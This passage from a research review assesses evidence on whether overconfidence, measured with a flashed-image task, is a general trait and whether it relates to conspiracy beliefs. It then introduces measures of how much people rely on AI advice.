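Pennycook told Dolan that a general tendency to be overconfident may make someone more likely to come to believe in conspiracies. That is plausible, but correlations can't show it, and the one experiment on the question doesn't support it. *Nobody Knows Better* (2026) measured overconfidence in people's knowledge, without using the image task, and again found that it went with conspiracy beliefs. But when the researchers tried to change people's overconfidence, they found no evidence of an effect on belief in COVID-19 conspiracies. Exposing people to a conspiracy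 theory about Jeffrey Epstein's death did not make them more overconfident either. The failure to change COVID-19 beliefs is weak evidence, because a general tendency to be overconfident may take years to form. For now, though, it is safer to treat the image score as a correlate of conspiracy beliefs than as a measure of what causes them.

### Headlines, and two kinds of confidence

Banerjee and colleagues ran a more independent test, because neither Binnendyk nor Pennycook was among the researchers. Their 503 participants completed the six-image version of the task, then judged twenty headlines, ten of them false, and rated how sure they were of each judgment from 1 to 7. The study could therefore compare people who are confident in general with people who are confident about a particular answer.

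People who thought they had done better on the images were worse at telling true headlines from false ones, but people were more accurate on headlines when they were more confident in that particular judgment. Accuracy here is the gap between how often people called true headlines true and how often they called false ones true. This gap was about 7 percentage points smaller among people whose estimate of their performance on the images was one standard deviation higher, nearly all because they believed false headlines more often. The gap was about 10 points larger when confidence in a particular judgment was one standard deviation higher.

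Banerjee and colleagues repeated the study with 498 people from Prolific and replicated only one of the two results. Confidence in particular judgments again went with better discernment, and more strongly than before. General confidence made the gap only 1.6 points smaller, which was not statistically significant. Averaging the two samples, weighted by precision, gives a difference of about 4 points, so the effect may be real but smaller than the first sample suggested.

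The change of platform may be part of the explanation, since the first sample came from Lucid, which reaches a more representative public. It can't be the whole explanation, because Binnendyk and Pennycook found their correlation of −0.28 with headline accuracy on Prolific. They used different headlines and a simpler analysis that did not account for political party or how sure people were of each answer. The claim that people with high scores are worse at spotting false news therefore has some support, but less than the link with pseudo-profound sentences, which appeared in three separate samples.

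A researcher measuring overconfidence can't replace the image task with a question about how sure people are of the judgments she is studying, because people who are surer of those judgments are often more likely to be right.

### Responses to corrections

*Does overconfidence undermine misinformation interventions?* (Binnendyk, Wang and colleagues, 2024) is closer to the subject of advice. It tested whether people with high scores benefit less from being told that a claim is false. In one study, 500 people saw fact-checks after reading social media posts and 505 did not. The fact-checks lowered average belief in the posts by 1.01 points, but this effect was 0.06 points smaller for each additional unit of the image score. In another study, 492 people received tips on spotting manipulation, such as emotional language, and 508 did not. The tips improved people's ability to tell manipulative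 posts from neutral ones by 0.75 points, but this effect was 0.23 points smaller for each additional unit of the score.

In both studies, people who overrated themselves benefited slightly less from outside help, as one would expect if they were more reluctant to take correction. This evidence is weak because both results only just reached statistical significance (p = 0.034 and 0.042), and results that close to the threshold often fail to replicate. Neither study involved AI advice or measured how much people thought the help had influenced them.

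## Are some people overconfident in general?

The Generalized Overconfidence Task can work as intended only if some people are overconfident in general. People gave similar estimates when they saw more images fifteen days later, but that consistency could be specific to blurry pictures. If the task does measure a general tendency, people who overrate themselves on the images should also tend to overrate themselves at arithmetic, general knowledge or predicting football results. Psychologists disagree about whether they do, although the correlations reported by the two sides differ much less than their conclusions.

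### A common core

Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2026) argue that some people do tend to be overconfident in general, in *Individual differences in overconfidence: A common core and its motivational and cognitive correlates*. They studied the same people across domains, time periods and three forms of overconfidence: overestimation (of one's score), overplacement (overrating one's rank) and overprecision (being too sure of one's answers). They conclude that the forms share a "core overconfidence" that is stable over both short and long periods. Binnendyk and Pennycook report that the correlations between the forms ranged from 0.22 to 0.59 in a 2023 version of this work, so people who showed one form tended to show the others.

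The tests in the 2023 version covered geography, history, literature and science. Binnendyk and Pennycook object that the results depend on how well people performed. Someone who hardly reads will probably do badly in all four subjects and so look overconfident in all four, even if she rates herself no higher than other people rate themselves.

To address this, Lawson and colleagues later ran additional studies in which they kept the correlations in accuracy between tasks as low as they could, and people still differed reliably in overconfidence. Core overconfidence also correlated with traits such as narcissism and actively open-minded thinking (a willingness to weigh evidence against one's own view). Each of these correlations generally arose through either confidence or accuracy. So a person can have a high core score because she rates herself highly or because she performs badly, and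 only the self-rating should affect her estimate on the flashed images.

Results on the image task are correlated with results on other tests of overconfidence. In Binnendyk and Pennycook's first study, people's estimates of their performance on the image task correlated at 0.18 with overconfidence on the reasoning test and at 0.25 with overconfidence on the numeracy test. Scores on the image task correlated more strongly, at 0.42, with scores on Lawson and colleagues' three-question test with the jellybeans.

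Binnendyk and Pennycook accept that correlations of 0.18 and 0.25 are far too low for the three tasks to be measuring the same thing. They blame the other two tests, on which people's skill affects the result. The reasoning test's questions are also designed to make a wrong answer feel obviously right, so even modest people become sure of themselves. The higher correlation with the jellybean test fits this explanation, because nobody actually makes a guess in that test and so differences in skill can't affect the score.

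### Baseball, puzzles and body weights

Li and colleagues reached a more sceptical conclusion in *Is overconfidence an individual difference?*, a journal article published in 2025, after the poster. They recruited baseball fans, partly because people in a preliminary survey had picked sports forecasting as the activity most likely to reveal who is overconfident. The 381 fans in the final sample predicted the winners of ten games, tried to find the missing piece in each of ten visual patterns, and guessed the weights of ten people from photographs. A guess within 10 pounds counted as correct.

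After each task, the fans estimated their own score and the average score of everyone in the study. They also moved eleven sliders to estimate what percentage of participants had got each score from 0 to 10. Li and colleagues used these answers to calculate all three forms of overconfidence for each task, and checked whether the same people were overconfident each time.

| Correlation between tasks | Baseball and puzzles | Baseball and weights | Puzzles and weights | Average | Average ten months later |
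|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overestimation | 0.22 | 0.15 | −0.01 | 0.12 | 0.15 |
| Overplacement | 0.19 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| Overprecision | above 0.6 | above 0.6 | above 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.65 |

Whether a fan had overestimated his score on the puzzles did not help predict whether he would overestimate his score on the weights. As a group, the fans greatly overestimated how many weights they had guessed correctly (they believed they got 5.40 right and actually got 1.85), but those who overestimated the most were mostly not the ones who had overestimated their puzzle scores.

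Ten months later, Li and colleagues invited the fans back, added the image task, and got usable data from 138 people. They report in a poster that overconfidence on the images correlated weakly with overconfidence on the other three tasks, about as strongly as those tasks correlated with one another. With so few people, a measured correlation of 0.15 could easily reflect a true correlation anywhere from about 0 to 0.3. That range includes both of Binnendyk and Pennycook's figures, so the follow-up doesn't contradict them.

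It is also a flawed test of the image task. The returning fans estimated on average that they had got 2.36 out of 10 right, when they had got 5.57. Many of them probably gave low numbers because they had recognised almost nothing, rather than because they were very underconfident. The same problem led Binnendyk and Pennycook to reword their question. In an earlier experiment with the same task, Li and colleagues had asked people what score a guesser would most probably get, and told them the answer, before they estimated their own scores. Their average estimate was 4.39. They were different people and had scored about one point higher, but a better understanding of guessing probably explains much of the gap. If some of the returning fans' low answers meant a low score and others meant few images recognised, that would have weakened any correlation with other tasks.

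Overconfidence was also less stable over time than an ordinary personality trait. Over ten months, the correlations for the three original tasks were between 0.17 and 0.46, compared with 0.73 for narcissism, even though two of the tasks used identical questions both times. Li and colleagues also had 135 football fans predict ten games and then ten more a week later, and found correlations between the two weeks of 0.29 for overestimation and 0.21 for overplacement. Even the jellybean test predicted overestimation poorly in this study. People with high scores on it overestimated their football predictions somewhat more in the first week (0.21) but not in the second (0.03).

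### Is overprecision the exception?

From these results, Li and colleagues conclude that overestimation and overplacement are too inconsistent to count as traits, and that overprecision is the best candidate. If they are right, the image task does not measure a trait, because its single estimate measures overestimation. But the high figures for overprecision may result largely from how they calculated it.

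To measure overprecision, Li and colleagues subtracted the spread of scores that a person predicted with the sliders from the real spread. The real spread for each task is the same for everybody, so people differ on this measure only because they predicted different spreads. The correlation of 0.68 therefore shows that people who drew a narrow spread for one task tended to draw a narrow spread for the others. For overestimation, Li and colleagues subtracted each person's own score, which is affected by luck, so comparing the consistency of the two measures is uneven. Some of the consistency in overprecision could also come from a habit of moving the eleven sliders in a certain way. On average, the predicted spreads were too wide, so most of these people were not overprecise.

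Li and colleagues had their own doubts about this measure, so they tested it against others. After the image task, 242 people estimated their score and then expressed in four ways how sure they were that the estimate was right to within one point. They gave a rating from 1 to 7, bet up to a dollar of their bonus, named a range that they were 90% sure contained their score, and spread probabilities over the possible scores. If people have a definite sense of their own certainty, the four answers should agree fairly well. Li and colleagues simulated perfectly consistent people, added as much random noise as they saw in the real answers, and got an average correlation of 0.46 among the answers. The real average was 0.11 for the image task and 0.20 for predictions about a basketball final.

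This is good evidence that how researchers ask about certainty matters a great deal. It is only weak evidence against the performance estimate, because people were saying how sure they were *of their estimate*. A woman who is certain that she recognised nothing should bet the whole dollar, but on the image task she would enter 0.

### Stable confidence and stable overconfidence

Some people who are always sure of themselves are usually right, so confident people are not necessarily overconfident. Li and colleagues found that confidence was more consistent than overconfidence. The football fans' estimates of their own scores correlated at 0.46 over a week, while their actual scores correlated at only 0.14. In the baseball survey, estimates for different tasks were also positively related, although the link between puzzles and weights (0.09) was too weak to be statistically significant.

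Li and colleagues argue that researchers must still account for accuracy, because overconfidence is by definition confidence that exceeds accuracy. Binnendyk and Pennycook reply that subtracting a score that is mostly luck only adds noise. Each argument is right for some tasks. High estimates on a numeracy test may be accurate, so the score has to count. But when nobody has any lasting skill at a task, everyone has the same expected score. Subtracting it from each person's estimate doesn't change their ranking, so those who give the highest estimates are also the most overconfident.

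Forecasting baseball seems to be a task of this kind. The fans got 5.02 games out of ten right, no better than tossing a coin, and their estimates were almost unrelated to their scores (a correlation of 0.08). Subtracting the scores probably hid part of the correlation between the fans' estimates on baseball and on the weights. If each person's score on one task was unrelated to both their score and their estimate on the other, the correlation of 0.15 between the two overestimation figures implies a correlation of about 0.24 between the estimates, which is higher but still not strong.

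Research on how people judge their own thinking gives more support to the idea that some people are more confident in general. In *Is There a G Factor for Metacognition?*, Mazancieux, Fleming and colleagues (2020) had 181 young adults in France do four tasks. They remembered pairs of words, answered general knowledge questions, judged which of two circles held more dots, and added up the numbers in a string of letters and digits that had appeared for a second. Each task had forty questions with two answer options, and participants rated their confidence after each answer. For five of the six pairs of tasks, people who were more confident on one task were generally more confident on the other, with correlations from 0.21 to 0.39. The link for the sixth pair was too weak to be clear.

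Accuracy varied in that study, so the more able participants may have been more confident for good reason. *How trait confidence and communication shape dyadic decision outcomes and confidence matching* (2026) summarises many studies that found a broad confidence trait across general knowledge, logic and perception tasks. People with higher cognitive ability tended to be more confident, but ability and confidence were clearly separate. There is therefore good evidence that some people are more confident in general, and part of that extra confidence is probably justified.

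Some differences in confidence are justified by differences in accuracy, and one way to remove these is to give everyone the same accuracy. Seow, Fleming and Hauser (2025), in *Metacognitive biases in anxiety-depression and compulsivity extend across perception and memory*, did this by adjusting the difficulty during the tasks. In one task, 327 people had to remember which animals they had just seen, and in the other they judged which of two boxes contained more dots. Two correct answers in a row made the next question harder and a wrong one made it easier, which kept nearly everyone close to 71% correct. Differences in accuracy could then explain little of the differences in average confidence.

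On both the perception task and the memory task, people with more symptoms of anxiety and depression were less confident, and people with more compulsive symptoms were more confident. Accuracy can't explain these differences. The image task is supposed to detect this sort of tendency, but two tasks with the same kind of rating are limited evidence that it is general.

When Seow and colleagues analysed several measures of confidence together, they also found that compulsive symptoms went with higher confidence in single answers but lower estimates of the total score afterwards. The recommended score on the image task averages item confidence with the performance estimate. In people with this pattern, the two would partly cancel out, so someone unusually sure of each answer could get an ordinary score.

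### A weak trait or a noisy measure?

The two sides would probably agree on most of the numbers above, but they disagree about how large a correlation has to be to indicate a trait. Li and colleagues cite an old rule of thumb from the psychologist Walter Mischel, who regarded correlations below 0.4 between behaviors in different situations as poor consistency. Overestimation falls well short of this standard. Li and colleagues also acknowledge that other psychologists call 0.3 a moderate correlation in personality research, and they invite readers to draw their own conclusions.

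But noise limits how high a correlation can go. The standard formula is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of A × reliability of B)

where the reliability of a measure is, roughly, its correlation with itself on another occasion. Overestimation had a correlation of 0.29 over one week in the football study. If two tasks are both as noisy as that, their overestimation scores can't be expected to correlate above 0.29, even if exactly the same tendency lies behind both. An observed correlation of 0.12 or 0.15 would then imply a true one of about 0.4 or 0.5.

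Corrected figures like these should not be trusted much. Applying the same formula to the observed correlation of 0.25 between the image task and the numeracy test gives an estimated true correlation of 0.56 with the reliabilities from Binnendyk and Pennycook's Study 2a, and 0.81 with those from Study 2b. Both estimates are probably too high, because the reliabilities come from shorter versions of the image task. Attributing a low correlation over time to noise is also circular, because the correlation would also be low if people had no stable tendency.

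Li and colleagues argue that noise can't fully explain their results, because the same participants answered questionnaires on narcissism and open-mindedness consistently. This rules out carelessness as the main cause, but the measure of overconfidence could still be too crude. People estimated their score only once on each task, while the narcissism questionnaire had sixteen questions. Li and colleagues list this as a limitation.

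Averaging over many tasks is the usual remedy, and it helps to explain how Lawson and colleagues can call the correlations between single measures modest and still find strong evidence of a trait. If *k* tasks have an average correlation of *r* with one another, the reliability of a person's average over all of them is

*k* × *r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) × *r*)

With an *r* of 0.12, three tasks give a reliability of only 0.29, but twenty give 0.73. A researcher with enough tasks could therefore identify quite reliably who is overconfident on average, even with the weak correlations that led Li and colleagues to doubt that the trait exists.

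Such a trait would be real but would explain little of a person's overconfidence on any one occasion. If a single tendency accounts for the whole correlation of 0.12 and affects all the tasks equally, it explains only 12% of the differences in overestimation on each of them. The other 88% comes from luck, skill and whatever people happen to believe about baseball or body weight. A study of 1,120 twins, *Heritability of different measures of overconfidence* (Tymula and colleagues, 2025), suggests something similar. It attributed about 19% of the variation in overestimation and 17% of the variation in overplacement to genes, and most of the rest to environmental influences that twins don't share. In twin studies, that category normally also contains measurement error. So overconfidence probably has a lasting component, but the twin study doesn't show how large it is, for the same reason that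 the study of fans didn't.

### What would settle the dispute

Li and colleagues mention a 2024 collaboration with Binnendyk and Pennycook, from the other camp, that found relatively high correlations between people's item confidence on various tasks. They regard the result as inconclusive because people expressed their confidence in the same way each time, so a person who tends to choose the right-hand end of a slider would look confident about everything. This worry is reasonable, because the ratings, bets and ranges in their own experiment agreed so poorly.

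A decisive study would need reliable measures that differ in both subject and format. For example, several hundred people could rate their confidence after each flashed image, and on another day bet money on their answers to a memory test whose difficulty adjusts until everyone is equally accurate. Item confidence on the images had a reliability of 0.77. If the bets were as reliable, a true correlation of 0.6 between the two measures would appear as about 0.46, and a true correlation of 0.15 as about 0.12. With 400 participants, the margin of error is about ±0.1, so the study could distinguish the two correlations.

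A result near 0.46, repeated with other pairs of tasks, would be hard to explain without a general tendency to be overconfident. Critics could no longer attribute it to skill or the use of a slider. A result near 0.12 would mean that noise was not the main problem. The image score would then mostly reflect how people feel about guessing at blurry pictures, and its links with conspiracy beliefs and pseudo-profound sentences would need another explanation.

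## What else could a high estimate mean?

Binnendyk and Pennycook take a high estimate on the image task to mean that someone thinks she is good at mental tasks in general. But people may also give a high estimate because they recognised some of the images, thought the task was easy, misread the question or wanted to look clever. Some of these reasons would also explain why people give similar answers two weeks apart, and a few could produce a correlation with conspiracy beliefs.

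### Some of the images are recognisable

Binnendyk and Pennycook's participants averaged 5.93 correct answers in Study 1a and 5.92 in Study 1b, so the right entry for an average participant was about 1, and people who entered 1 weren't overconfident. The participants' above-chance scores probably come from real recognition. Zhou and Firestone put the correct label in a random position each time, so their participants couldn't have done well just by favoring one button.

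The average entry in Study 1a was 1.79, nearly twice the right answer, and a simple mistake might explain this. Suppose a woman recognises two of the ten images and guesses the other eight. She should expect to get 2 + 4 = 6 right, which is one above chance. But she may well enter 2, because she recognised two. In general, recognising *k* images raises the expected score by only *k*/2, since a guesser would have got half of them right anyway. If everyone entered the number they had recognised, the average entry would be about 1.86, close to the actual 1.79.

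The match may be a coincidence, and this mistake can't explain why some people enter more than others. Someone who recognised four images would usually score higher than someone who recognised none, but people with high entries didn't score higher than people with low ones.

The 0 to 5 scale also raises the average. Imagine seven people who believe they got 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9 right. Their average belief is 6, which is about what people score, so as a group they are neither overconfident nor underconfident. But the first three can only enter 0, so the group's average entry is 1.43 instead of 1.

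So the test is poor evidence that people *in general* overrate themselves, although researchers can still use it to compare individuals.

### How easy the images seemed

Someone who enters 3 may think they have an unusually good eye, or that the pictures were easy and everybody recognised plenty. In Study 2b, Binnendyk and Pennycook also asked people how many images other Prolific users had identified beyond chance. The answers about other people were almost as stable over 15 days as those about themselves (correlations of 0.51 and 0.53). Overplacement, which depends on the difference between the two answers, had a correlation of only 0.11, which was not statistically significant.

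This complicates the claim that high estimates reflect how people see themselves. If people give high estimates because they think they are especially able, how far they rate themselves above others should be stable too. A woman who enters 3 for herself and 3 for everyone else claims no special ability, but she gets the same test score as a man who enters 3 for himself and 0 for everyone else.

People seem to judge others partly by how hard a task looks. In one experiment in *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents*, participants watched agents choose which of two countries had the larger population. They thought the agents were more confident when the questions were easier and when the agents answered quickly.

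Binnendyk and Pennycook reply that overplacement is a noisy measure, and that people know very little about how others do on such an unfamiliar task. Luck in people's scores may add to the noise. Researchers usually calculate overplacement by taking how much better than others a person thinks they did and subtracting how much better they really did. Binnendyk and Pennycook don't give their formula, but if they did this, part of the instability comes from the scores. Subtracting the score from the estimate lowered the estimate's own correlation from 0.53 to 0.32.

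Someone's high opinion of her own performance could also raise her estimate of everyone else's, because with so little to go on, she may assume that other people saw what she saw. This would fit with the research on conspiracy beliefs, in which the most overconfident people also most overestimated how many others agreed with them.

Some evidence suggests that self-regard plays a part. People with high estimates on the images also tended to overplace themselves on the numeracy and reasoning tests (correlations of 0.25 and 0.27). But doing badly on those tests also raises overplacement, so these correlations don't isolate self-regard. For now, a high estimate is better evidence that someone misjudged how well people can recognise the images than that they think they're better than others.

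Research on vision helps explain how a task can seem easy when it isn't. A confidence-accuracy dissociation occurs when one condition makes people more confident than another but no more accurate. In *Confidence-accuracy dissociations in perceptual decision making*, Rahnev counts well over fifty studies that report one. In one of them, participants saw two overlaid striped patterns, one tilted left and one tilted right, and judged which had the higher contrast. They were more confident but no more accurate when both patterns had high contrast.

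Participants take the image task on their own screens, and a large, bright screen might similarly make the images feel clearer without making them easier to identify. Most people would presumably use the same screen two weeks later, so their estimates would look stable. Binnendyk and Pennycook don't report what screens people used.

Another experiment in Rahnev's review is more favorable to Binnendyk and Pennycook. During a training phase, the experimenters falsely told people that they had done better or worse than others. This changed people's confidence in the next phase but not their accuracy. An unfounded belief about their own ability can therefore raise people's confidence on a visual task. But the belief here was about the task itself, not about mental ability in general.

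### Scale habits, carelessness and misunderstanding

Some people choose high numbers on almost any scale. Rahnev notes that a general bias towards high or low ratings is often enough to explain why people look overconfident or underconfident in perception experiments. Someone who favours high numbers might rate herself as sure of every image, call meaningless sentences profound and say she is familiar with made-up names.

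In *Biased and inattentive responding contribute to apparent metacognitive biases in mental health*, Sarna, Dar and Mazor (2026) looked for such habits directly. They had 195 people from Prolific judge which of two squares contained more dots and rate their confidence. People who later agreed more with deliberately neutral statements, such as that there are relatively few breeds of cats, had also been more confident about the dots (a correlation of 0.30). The study used other statements to identify people who weren't reading, including one about rearranging the furniture for the arrival of magical beans. The 50 people identified this way had an average confidence of 0.65, compared with 0.54 for the others.

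Careless answers can create false correlations. If only 10% of people have a certain symptom, and the lowest point on a five-point scale means "almost never", someone who answers at random will still report the symptom 80% of the time. Careless people therefore seem to have many rare symptoms, and because they also give high confidence ratings, the symptoms and confidence appear to be related. In Sarna and colleagues' experiment, the correlation between obsessive-compulsive symptoms and confidence fell from 0.28 to 0.16 when inattentive people were excluded, and to a non-significant 0.11 after also adjusting for the habit of agreeing. Seow and colleagues' finding that people with compulsive symptoms are more confident may have the same cause, which makes it weaker evidence for a general tendency.

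Few attentive people say yes to made-up names or false conspiracy theories, so these items resemble rare symptoms. And someone who picks a number from 0 to 5 at random will enter 2.5 on average, which is more than the real average of 1.79. Study 1a shows a hint of carelessness. The number of images people got right is almost pure luck and should predict nothing, but those who got fewer right claimed to know slightly more made-up items (−0.15). Careless participants would produce this pattern, since they would miss images that others recognise.

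Still, carelessness probably accounts for only a small part of the link with conspiracy beliefs. If a quarter of Binnendyk and Pennycook's participants had been careless, and had differed from the rest as much as Sarna and colleagues' careless participants did, carelessness alone would have produced a correlation of about 0.1. The actual correlation was 0.34. Binnendyk and Pennycook also removed people who failed an attention check at the start, so probably fewer than a quarter of the remaining participants were careless.

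There is good evidence that a habit of agreeing isn't the main explanation. Half of the twenty statements in the dogmatism questionnaire are dogmatic and half are the opposite, so agreeing with all of them wouldn't make someone score as more dogmatic, but dogmatic people still gave higher estimates. Someone who agrees with everything would also look intellectually humble, and people with high estimates didn't. The link with pseudo-profound sentences is less certain, because anyone who rates all five highly gets a high score. It is least certain for the recommended version of the test, which adds confidence sliders.

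The slider ratings are also less independent of one another than they seem. In *Confidence Leak in Perceptual Decision Making* (Rahnev, Koizumi and colleagues, 2015), people saw forty red and blue letters and judged whether there were more Xs or Os, and whether there were more red or blue letters. When they felt surer of one judgment, they also tended to feel surer of the other, although letter and color were unrelated. This happened even when they reported their confidence in one judgment with a slider and showed their confidence in the other by choosing whether to skip the question for a small guaranteed reward. In the image task, someone who feels sure about the first picture may therefore rate the next ones higher too. That could inflate the internal consistency of 0.94, but it can't explain why people give similar ratings 15 days later.

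Misunderstanding is more of a problem for the single estimate. A participant who thinks she guessed throughout and got 5 right should enter 0. If she overlooks the words "beyond the chance level", she will enter 5 and look like one of the most overconfident people in the study, though she is one of the most modest. People who are bad with numbers are probably more likely to make this mistake, and they also believed more in conspiracy theories. So the mistake could produce some of the link between estimates and conspiracy beliefs. Binnendyk and Pennycook's regressions use one predictor at a time, so they don't show whether the link holds among people who are equally good with numbers.

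But confusion about the chance level can't explain the Study 2b results for item confidence, because that question doesn't mention chance. Item confidence predicted other outcomes at least as well as the estimate did, with correlations of 0.47 against 0.42 for pseudo-profound sentences, 0.39 against 0.38 for overclaiming, and 0.44 against 0.36 for made-up items.

### Boasting, and payment for accuracy

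People might also enter a number they don't believe because they want to look good. Binnendyk and Pennycook included four yes-or-no questions to detect this, such as whether the participant would ever lie to people, but they don't report the results. People who scored higher on the study's measures of overconfidence also rated themselves as somewhat more overconfident when asked directly (correlations from 0.19 to 0.32). Someone trying to make a good impression would be unlikely to give themselves a high rating for overconfidence, but someone who gives high ratings on every slider would do so.

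Paying people more for accurate estimates is a more direct way to test for boasting, because it gives a boaster a reason to say what she really believes. Someone who sincerely overrates herself has no reason to change her answer, since she expects her high estimate to be accurate. Binnendyk and Pennycook paid people for their time, at about £9 an hour, so boasting didn't reduce their pay.

Muthukrishna, Henrich and colleagues (2018), in *Overconfidence is universal?*, developed a method for this, the Elicitation of Genuine Overconfidence procedure. They tested 319 students in Japan, Hong Kong and Canada, and analysed Canadians of European and East Asian origin separately. The students took a mathematics test and a test of reading emotions from photographs of eyes. Before and after each test, they estimated their rank by distributing ten coins over ten bands, from the bottom tenth of students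 to the top tenth. At the end, each student drew a number from a box to select one of these four occasions, and kept any coins they had placed in the correct band that time.

For example, a student who expects to do a little better than average might put four coins on the band from 60 to 69%, two on each band next to it, and one on each of the next two. She wins four coins if she lands in the middle band and nothing if she comes in the top tenth. Other students, chosen at random, did the same with worthless tokens. Everyone also got a lottery entry for each correct answer, which gave them a reason not to bet on the bottom band and then fail on purpose. (Four students seem to have done so anyway, and the researchers excluded them.)

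Payment did not make the students more modest. Their average predicted rank changed by between −1 and +4 percentile points across the four groups, and none of these changes was statistically significant. Overplacement, the predicted rank minus the real one, did not clearly fall in any group. It rose by 11 points among the Japanese students, mostly because the paid students did worse than the unpaid ones, while predicting ranks only about 4 points higher.

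Payment seems to have had more effect on how sure students were. Those who played for money spread their coins more widely, although the difference was clear only in Hong Kong. On average they won about one coin, the same as if they had put one coin on every band, so they knew very little about where they stood.

This is reasonable evidence that people mostly believe their inflated self-ratings, but it comes from students predicting their rank on other tests. The groups were also too small to rule out a modest effect of payment. In Hong Kong, for example, the data are compatible with payment having lowered the predicted rank by almost 6 points.

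The payment rule has a defect, which Muthukrishna and colleagues acknowledge. Under what statisticians call a proper scoring rule, people expect to earn the most by reporting exactly what they believe. Suppose the student in the example thinks her chances of landing in the five bands are 40%, 20%, 20%, 10% and 10%. If she spreads her coins in those proportions, she can expect to win

10 × (0.4² + 0.2² + 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.1²) = 2.6 coins

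If she puts all ten on the most likely band, she can expect to win 4. So the rule rewards her for reporting honestly which band is most likely, but not for reporting honestly how sure she is.

Muthukrishna and colleagues say that researchers could easily adapt the procedure to measure overestimation. In the image task, people could spread ten coins over the possible scores from 0 to 10, with half of the participants playing for money. If high estimates are mostly boasts, the paid group should give lower ones, and their estimates should be less closely related to conspiracy beliefs. If the two groups answer alike, the estimates are probably sincere. This version would also allow predictions below 5 and remove the confusing wording about the chance level.

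Payment may also make people concentrate, so it could lower estimates by reducing carelessness rather than boasting. It also couldn't distinguish people who think highly of themselves from people who think the images were easy, because both would be reporting what they believe.

### Good eyes or a good mind?

Binnendyk and Pennycook concede that the test may measure only overconfidence about perception. Someone proud of her eyesight may think she did well on the flashed images even if she doesn't think highly of her reasoning.

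The images may even look different to different people. Rahnev thinks most dissociations between confidence and accuracy come from "variance neglect". When the signals in a person's visual system become noisier, they more often come out strong by accident. People don't allow enough for this, so they feel sure more often without being right more often. In one experiment, magnetic pulses to the visual part of the brain made people less accurate but more confident. Someone whose visual system is unusually noisy might therefore have a vivid impression of an armadillo where others see static, and her high estimate would have nothing to do with her opinion of herself. This is a conjecture, because the evidence compares experimental conditions rather than people.

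High estimates correlate with overconfidence on the numeracy and jellybean tests, which don't involve looking at anything. This suggests that the test measures more than beliefs about eyesight. In Mazancieux and colleagues' study, people who were more confident about judging dots were also more confident about general knowledge, though not clearly about remembered word pairs. Among Li and colleagues' baseball fans, overestimation did not carry over from the visual puzzles to the photographs, which is a little surprising if people bring the same opinion of their eyesight to every visual task.

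The best reply comes from *Is Overconfidence a Trait?*, in which two research teams agreed on the critical tests and recorded their predictions before collecting data. They gave 942 American adults several new tasks on which success was supposed to be a matter of chance. People who were more confident on one task were more confident on the others, and the relationships were robust. Skill can't easily explain this, and neither can people's opinion of their eyesight, unless all the tasks were visual. A habit of giving high ratings could still explain it, if people rated their confidence the same way on every task. The two teams conclude only that overconfidence "might be a trait".

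### Estimates that lean towards the middle

Binnendyk and Pennycook also accept that some people's estimates may move further from extreme values than others' do. In Moore and Healy's formula, those people would be giving more weight to the score they expected beforehand.

Two people might both expect to get 7 out of 10 on the images and then feel that they had only been guessing, which would give them 5. The first gives her expectation a weight of 0.2, so she estimates her score at 0.2 × 7 + 0.8 × 5 = 5.4. The second gives it a weight of 0.6 and estimates 6.2. The second looks more overconfident, although both had the same expectation and impression.

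Now suppose the experimenter shows the images for longer, and both feel they got 9 right. The first will estimate 8.6 and the second 7.8, so the second now looks more *underconfident*. She stays closer to her expectation, which looks like overconfidence on a very hard task even though she doesn't overrate herself in general.

Everyone who takes the image task gets the hard version, on which people score near chance, so the existing data can't separate these possibilities. Binnendyk and Pennycook suggest also testing people on an easier version, on which they would score higher. People who overrate themselves in general should give the highest estimates on both versions, while people whose estimates lean towards the middle should give high estimates on the hard version and low ones on the easy version.

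## Do people notice how much AI advice influences them?

People may overestimate their performance on the flashed images for several reasons, but none of them involves advice. To find out whether people notice how AI advice affects their decisions, a researcher has to measure the effect, ask people to estimate it, and express both in the same units. Few experiments do all of this, so most of the evidence is indirect.

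### Measuring the influence

When a question has two possible answers, the usual measure is the switch fraction. People answer, see the AI's answer and answer again. The researcher then looks only at the questions on which the AI disagreed with their first answer:

switch fraction = switches to the AI's answer / disagreements with the AI

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, had online workers make fifty predictions each from short profiles. Some predicted whether an American earned more than $50,000 a year, others whether a defendant would reoffend within two years, and others whether a speed dater would want to meet a partner again. Each AI adviser was right 70% of the time. Among people with one adviser, 80% to 86% of final answers matched the AI's, but people who first disagreed with the AI switched to its answer only 33% to 54% of the time. Much of the agreement came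 from people who had already given the same answer before seeing the AI's.

For numerical answers, researchers use the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final answer − initial answer) / (advice − initial answer)

Suppose a woman guesses that a repair will cost $200, the AI estimates $300, and she settles on $260. She moved $60 of the $100 between her guess and the AI's estimate, so her weight of advice is 0.6. It would be 0 if she had ignored the AI and 1 if she had adopted its estimate. The measure is undefined when the advice equals the first answer, and it can be extreme when the two are close. If the AI had estimated $202 and she had settled on $210, her weight of advice would be 5.

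Rahman and colleagues adapted this measure to rankings of three stocks. They added up how many places each stock would have to move to turn a person's initial ranking into the AI's, then calculated what fraction of that distance the person covered. They excluded the 35 people whose initial ranking matched the AI's, because they had no distance to cover.

Advice can also affect people without changing their answers, and neither formula counts this as influence. In most conditions, Tsuchiya and Baba's participants became more confident after seeing advice. People may also stop thinking about their first answer once the AI confirms it.

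The switch fraction also treats good and bad switches alike. Raees and Papangelis quote a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and to act on the difference. Two rates measure it:

relative positive AI reliance (RAIR) = switches to correct advice / disagreements in which the AI was right

relative positive self-reliance (RSR) = correct first answers kept / disagreements in which the AI was wrong

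Someone who always gives way to the AI has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0. Someone who never does has 0 and 1, and someone who tosses a coin each time will average 0.5 on both. The two rates add up to 1 in all these cases, so only a sum above 1 suggests that a person can tell good advice from bad. These are the averages for Tsuchiya and Baba's participants with one adviser:

| Prediction | Switch fraction | RAIR | RSR | Sum |
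|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.49 | 1.08 |
| Reoffending | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.73 | 1.09 |
| Dating | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.56 | 0.98 |

People switched to the AI's advice much less often on questions about reoffending than on questions about income, but they were about equally poor at choosing when to switch. On questions about dating, they switched to wrong advice slightly more often (44%) than to correct advice (42%).

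### The awareness gap, worked through

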